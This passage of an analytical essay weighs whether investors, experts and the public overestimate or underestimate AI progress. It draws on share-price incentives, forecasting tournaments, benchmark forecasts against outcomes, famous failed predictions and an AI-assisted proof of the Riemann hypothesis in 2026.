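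A fund can make this approach fairly safe by spreading its money. If it backs 20 companies that each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). But the chances of AI companies are far from independent, because most of them would fail together if progress in language models stopped. Investors who forget this underestimate their risk, which is a different mistake from overestimating what AI can do.

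Share prices can also be too high when investors' beliefs are right on average. Suppose five investors estimate this company's chance of success at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, and the average, 10%, is correct. If each will pay up to what they think the shares are worth, the most optimistic investor will win by paying slightly more than the second most optimistic would, or just over $30 billion (15% of $200 billion). That price is about 50% too high. Jobs at AI companies attract optimists in a similar way, so the staff would probably expect more of AI than the public does even if they owned no shares.

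Investors may also be right about AI's abilities but wrong about profits, as buyers of shares in Lisp machine companies were. An AI system might do routine legal research as well as someone who charges $100 an hour, at a cost of $1 for an hour's worth of work. If only one company had such a system, it could charge $80. If five companies had one, competition would push the price towards $1, and most of the benefit would go to their customers. A fall in AI shares would therefore be poor evidence that AI's abilities had been overestimated.

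Insiders may also invest because they know more. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up suggests that some of the staff's optimism was justified. It's hard to separate what insiders have learned from what they would like to be true, because the same people have both the information and the shares.

### Does a financial interest change what people believe about AI?

No published study seems to isolate how a financial interest affects beliefs about what AI can do. The surveys of Anthropic's staff and of executives compare people who differ in many ways besides their financial interest.

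Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect that financial incentives raise estimates of AI capabilities. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of participants read the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which a man injured in a road accident wanted $100,000. One played the injured man and the other the defendant. Both then guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a good guess. Those who played the injured man guessed about $14,500 higher on average. The difference was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the documents, which suggests that knowing their side changed how they read the evidence. An employee with shares in an AI company may read reports of its progress with a similar bias.

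*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave German tax advisers information about how far AI could automate their work. Advisers who received it raised their forecasts of their firm's revenue by 1.6 percentage points and of its profit by 2.6 points, but didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss staff. So beliefs about automation can change what people expect to earn, but the experiment didn't test whether expected earnings affect beliefs about automation.

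In METR's first trial, machine-learning experts and economists made almost equally wrong forecasts, although the machine-learning experts probably had more to gain from AI's success. If money were the main cause of such errors, the machine-learning experts' forecasts should have been less accurate. The comparison is rough because some of the economists may also have owned shares in technology companies, and the experts could earn money for an accurate forecast.

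A fairly cheap experiment could test directly whether owning AI shares raises people's estimates of what AI can do. Researchers could randomly give half the participants $100 of shares in an AI company and the other half $100 of shares in a supermarket chain, for example. Everyone would then read the same reports about a new model and estimate how many of a set of freelance projects it would complete. If the group with AI shares gave higher estimates, the shares would be the cause. Running the model on the projects would show which group's estimates were more accurate.

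## Underestimation and the record of AI forecasts

Many recent forecasts underestimated AI, even though people have financial reasons to overestimate it. A forecast that names an outcome and a date can be wrong in either direction, so past forecasts are good evidence of which error is more common.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the strongest case that people underestimate AI progress. He compared forecasts with AI's results over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much. Todd suggests that when these leaders predict something in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

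Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But most of his comparisons use published numbers that anyone can check.

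### Famous forecasts that were too high

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | False in 1985 and still false |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | Partly true for reading images, false for the whole job |
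| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | None in 2020, then a small service with safety monitors in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | "three to six months, where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | False for the industry at the deadline, roughly true for many teams by late 2026 |

Simon was wrong. By 1985 computers had taken over a lot of clerical arithmetic, but they couldn't drive a van or clean a room.

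Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, and that AI might take ten years to outperform them. Programs now match radiologists on some kinds of scan, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of these programs. But radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, compare the images with the patient's history and discuss them with surgeons. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and would be short of radiologists if they had followed his advice. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

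Other companies made promises like Musk's. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but Argo AI, the company developing the technology, closed in 2022. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers in several American cities. Driverless taxis still made only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, expects their share to double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. If he is right, driverless taxis will become common about ten years later than the companies promised.

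Amodei's forecast is harder to score because he didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025, just after his deadline, Google said AI generated nearly half of its new code, while Amodei said his forecast had come true at Anthropic and some other companies. He had also said in March that programmers would still need to specify what the software should do, so he wasn't predicting that AI would replace them within months.

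AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, counts Hinton's and Amodei's as misses. Neither prediction came true by its deadline, but a software company that ignored Amodei's for that reason would have been badly prepared for 2026.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are better evidence than famous quotations, because the organisers choose the questions in advance and score every answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 questions that now have answers. The AI results were much better than most of them expected:

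| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving a low probability to something that happens isn't necessarily a mistake, since about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. Here all four happened. If they were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. They weren't independent, because general progress in language models raised all of the scores. The table is therefore evidence of one large mistake about the pace of progress, not four separate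 ones.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Another survey, from the website AI Digest, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict results for the end of that year. Many were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

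| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

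These forecasters expected more of AI than almost anyone, yet they were too high on only one benchmark and much too low on revenue. The revenue error came partly from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the organisation's staff did very well overall, but one was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and the other two about RE-Bench.

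Some forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

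Forecasters may also have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting itself. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July AI had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024, so it had to estimate how well people would do now. The 2028 forecast could still turn out right, because matching superforecasters isn't the same as beating them. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that people who simply extended the trend had expected AI to win in 2026 or 2027.

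### What people expected of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several checking programs.

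Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In July 2025, just after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In February 2026, Howlett (2026) wrote that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

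People kept underestimating AI after it began to solve famous problems. In September OpenAI settled another Millennium Prize problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours. According to Williams, superforecasters nevertheless gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

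An earlier failure may have led some people to underestimate AI. On 10 August Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had proved in the attempt that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis says they do, up from 41.6%. The hypothesis covers every zero, and a method that raises the percentage may never reach 100%, so Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* could reasonably describe the hypothesis as no closer to a solution. Readers who concluded that AI was far from a proof were shown to be wrong within 15 weeks.

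Some of these low forecasts may not be underestimates of AI, partly because of how the questions were worded. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. The answer counts as yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication to do so. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of these rules, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

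Litt had doubted that AI could do high-quality research on its own, but Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge, an expert, so the proof doesn't show exactly how far Claude could have got without him.

A third reason is that people may have overestimated the problem's difficulty. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If it is correct, the hypothesis could be proved without AI in 2026, and people who expected it to remain open for decades misjudged the problem's difficulty as well as AI's abilities.

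None of this accounts for all of the year's progress. In October OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, and Litt had changed his mind before then. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he gave 3:1 odds in March 2025 that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers on its own as good as the best of 2025 at about the cost of a human expert, but by February 2026 he expected to lose.

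The proof's implications for other work are less clear. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Williams considers the possibility that the same ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, someone who underestimated AI at mathematics could still have judged it correctly at other kinds of work.

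### Why people underestimate AI

Many people judge AI by an old model or a free one. Karpathy blames this for much of the disagreement about AI, and it affects experts too. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that colleagues who had used only earlier models didn't appreciate how useful the new ones were. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some mathematicians had dismissed AI as too error-prone and began to experiment with it only after the Olympiad results in 2025. Their low opinion may have been accurate when they formed it, but they hadn't checked it since.

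People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a model's score on a test is 2% and doubles every six months. After a year it is 8%, a gain of six points. Someone who expects six more points each year will predict 17% after two and a half years, but the score by then is 64%. Todd admits to a mistake of this kind. He also set many of his forecasts halfway between the fast recent trend and an older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, though that result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned things that barely change. Scores can't double forever. The forecasters who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified expected rapid gains to continue, but progress slowed earlier than they thought.

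Distrust of company leaders can go too far. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland considered whether this was hype, decided to take it seriously, and gave twice the median probability for 2030. OpenAI solved one about 20 months after the statement, so Hassabis was wrong about the company but had good timing. Forecasters who dismissed his statement because he had something to sell ignored one of their best pieces of evidence.

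Some people redefine an ability once AI has it. Before 1997, many people thought a machine would need real intelligence to play world-class chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, they decided chess needed only fast calculation. Researchers call this the AI effect. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, so Claude's 17 million lines don't qualify.

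Someone can reasonably hold this opinion about what mathematics is for without underestimating AI. De Toffoli and Duede could agree that the hypothesis is true and that Claude helped to establish it. Changing one's mind about chess was reasonable too, since Deep Blue couldn't do anything else. The redefinition becomes an underestimate when people use it to predict that AI will fail at the next task. One test is whether they will name in advance a task that would change their opinion, and then change it if AI does that task.

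Amusing failures spread much further than ordinary successes. Suppose chatbots answer a billion questions a day and give a ridiculous answer to one in 100,000. They would produce 10,000 ridiculous answers a day, more than enough to fill a social media feed, but someone who asks 20 questions a day would get one about every 14 years. Old screenshots also keep circulating after the models have changed. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that models now count the letters in "strawberry" correctly. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster, had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

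No study seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes. The doubling example doesn't depend on psychology, so I suspect that cautious arithmetic causes much of the underestimation among careful forecasters, and that old models and screenshots matter more among the public.

### Tests and whole jobs

The record so far suggests that forecasts about AI's results on tests and formal problems, such as Olympiad medals and Millennium problems, have tended to be too low. Forecasts that AI will replace whole jobs have tended to be too high, as with radiologists, drivers and Simon's prediction about "any work".

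A plausible reason is that tests consist mostly of verifiable tasks, which AI does best, while a job also includes the hard-to-describe work around them. Changing a job also takes permission, equipment and trust. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

AI researchers seem to expect something similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that AI could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents apparently thought of more obstacles when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the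 previous year's survey, so the researchers themselves thought their earlier forecast had been too cautious.

Several cases don't fit the pattern:

- In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. Chess is as formal as a problem can be, and their forecast was much too high.
- In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. By 2010 Google's experimental cars were driving on public roads, with a person ready to take over. So people have both overestimated and underestimated self-driving cars.
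- Revenue is neither a test nor a formal problem, and forecasters have underestimated it repeatedly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they passed $100 billion in July.
- *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, expected the leading company to earn at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Yet Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.
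- Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right.

The last case matters most because it means that people don't generally overestimate how soon AI will replace jobs. Some famous people did, but panels of less famous forecasters were about right. The chess forecast suggests that the other half of the pattern is also limited, perhaps to the years since progress became steady enough to follow a trend.

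### Which forecasts people remember

Both lists depend heavily on who chose the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger is meant to record the loudest predictions, and only one of the five settled so far, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. Bold predictions get the most attention, and newspapers repeat the embarrassing failures for years. They have little reason to quote a hospital manager who said in 2016 that radiologists would still have jobs in 2026.

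The Ledger also has to turn vague statements into clear ones. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Because he wrote only that this might happen, almost no outcome could have proved him wrong, but the Ledger counts the forecast as a miss. Some programmers were using agents every day by the end of 2025, but Chen and Stratton found little sign that the firms they studied finished more work.

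Tournaments avoid this problem, but their organisers need questions with clear answers, so they ask about benchmark scores and maths problems and seldom about whether AI can run an accounts department. If panels mostly answer questions about tests and executives mostly make announcements about jobs, some of the apparent difference between forecasts about tests and forecasts about jobs could come from who made them.

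Long-range forecasts also bias the record towards underestimates. If a researcher said in 2024 that AI would solve a great maths problem in 2054, a solution in 2026 would show that the forecast was too late, but before 2054 nothing could show that it was too early. The long-range forecasts that events have already settled will therefore mostly be too cautious, even if the forecasters were right on average. The median of 2054 in the December 2024 survey and Tao's date of 2050 are both forecasts of this kind.

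Forecasts with a short, fixed deadline don't have this bias, because they can be checked on that date whether or not AI succeeds. The AI Digest survey is the best example here, and its error was smaller than that of the maths forecasts. The median forecast was clearly too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and nearly right on two. The same people expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the true share of 0.6%. They had volunteered through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so they may have assumed that other people thought about AI as much as they did.
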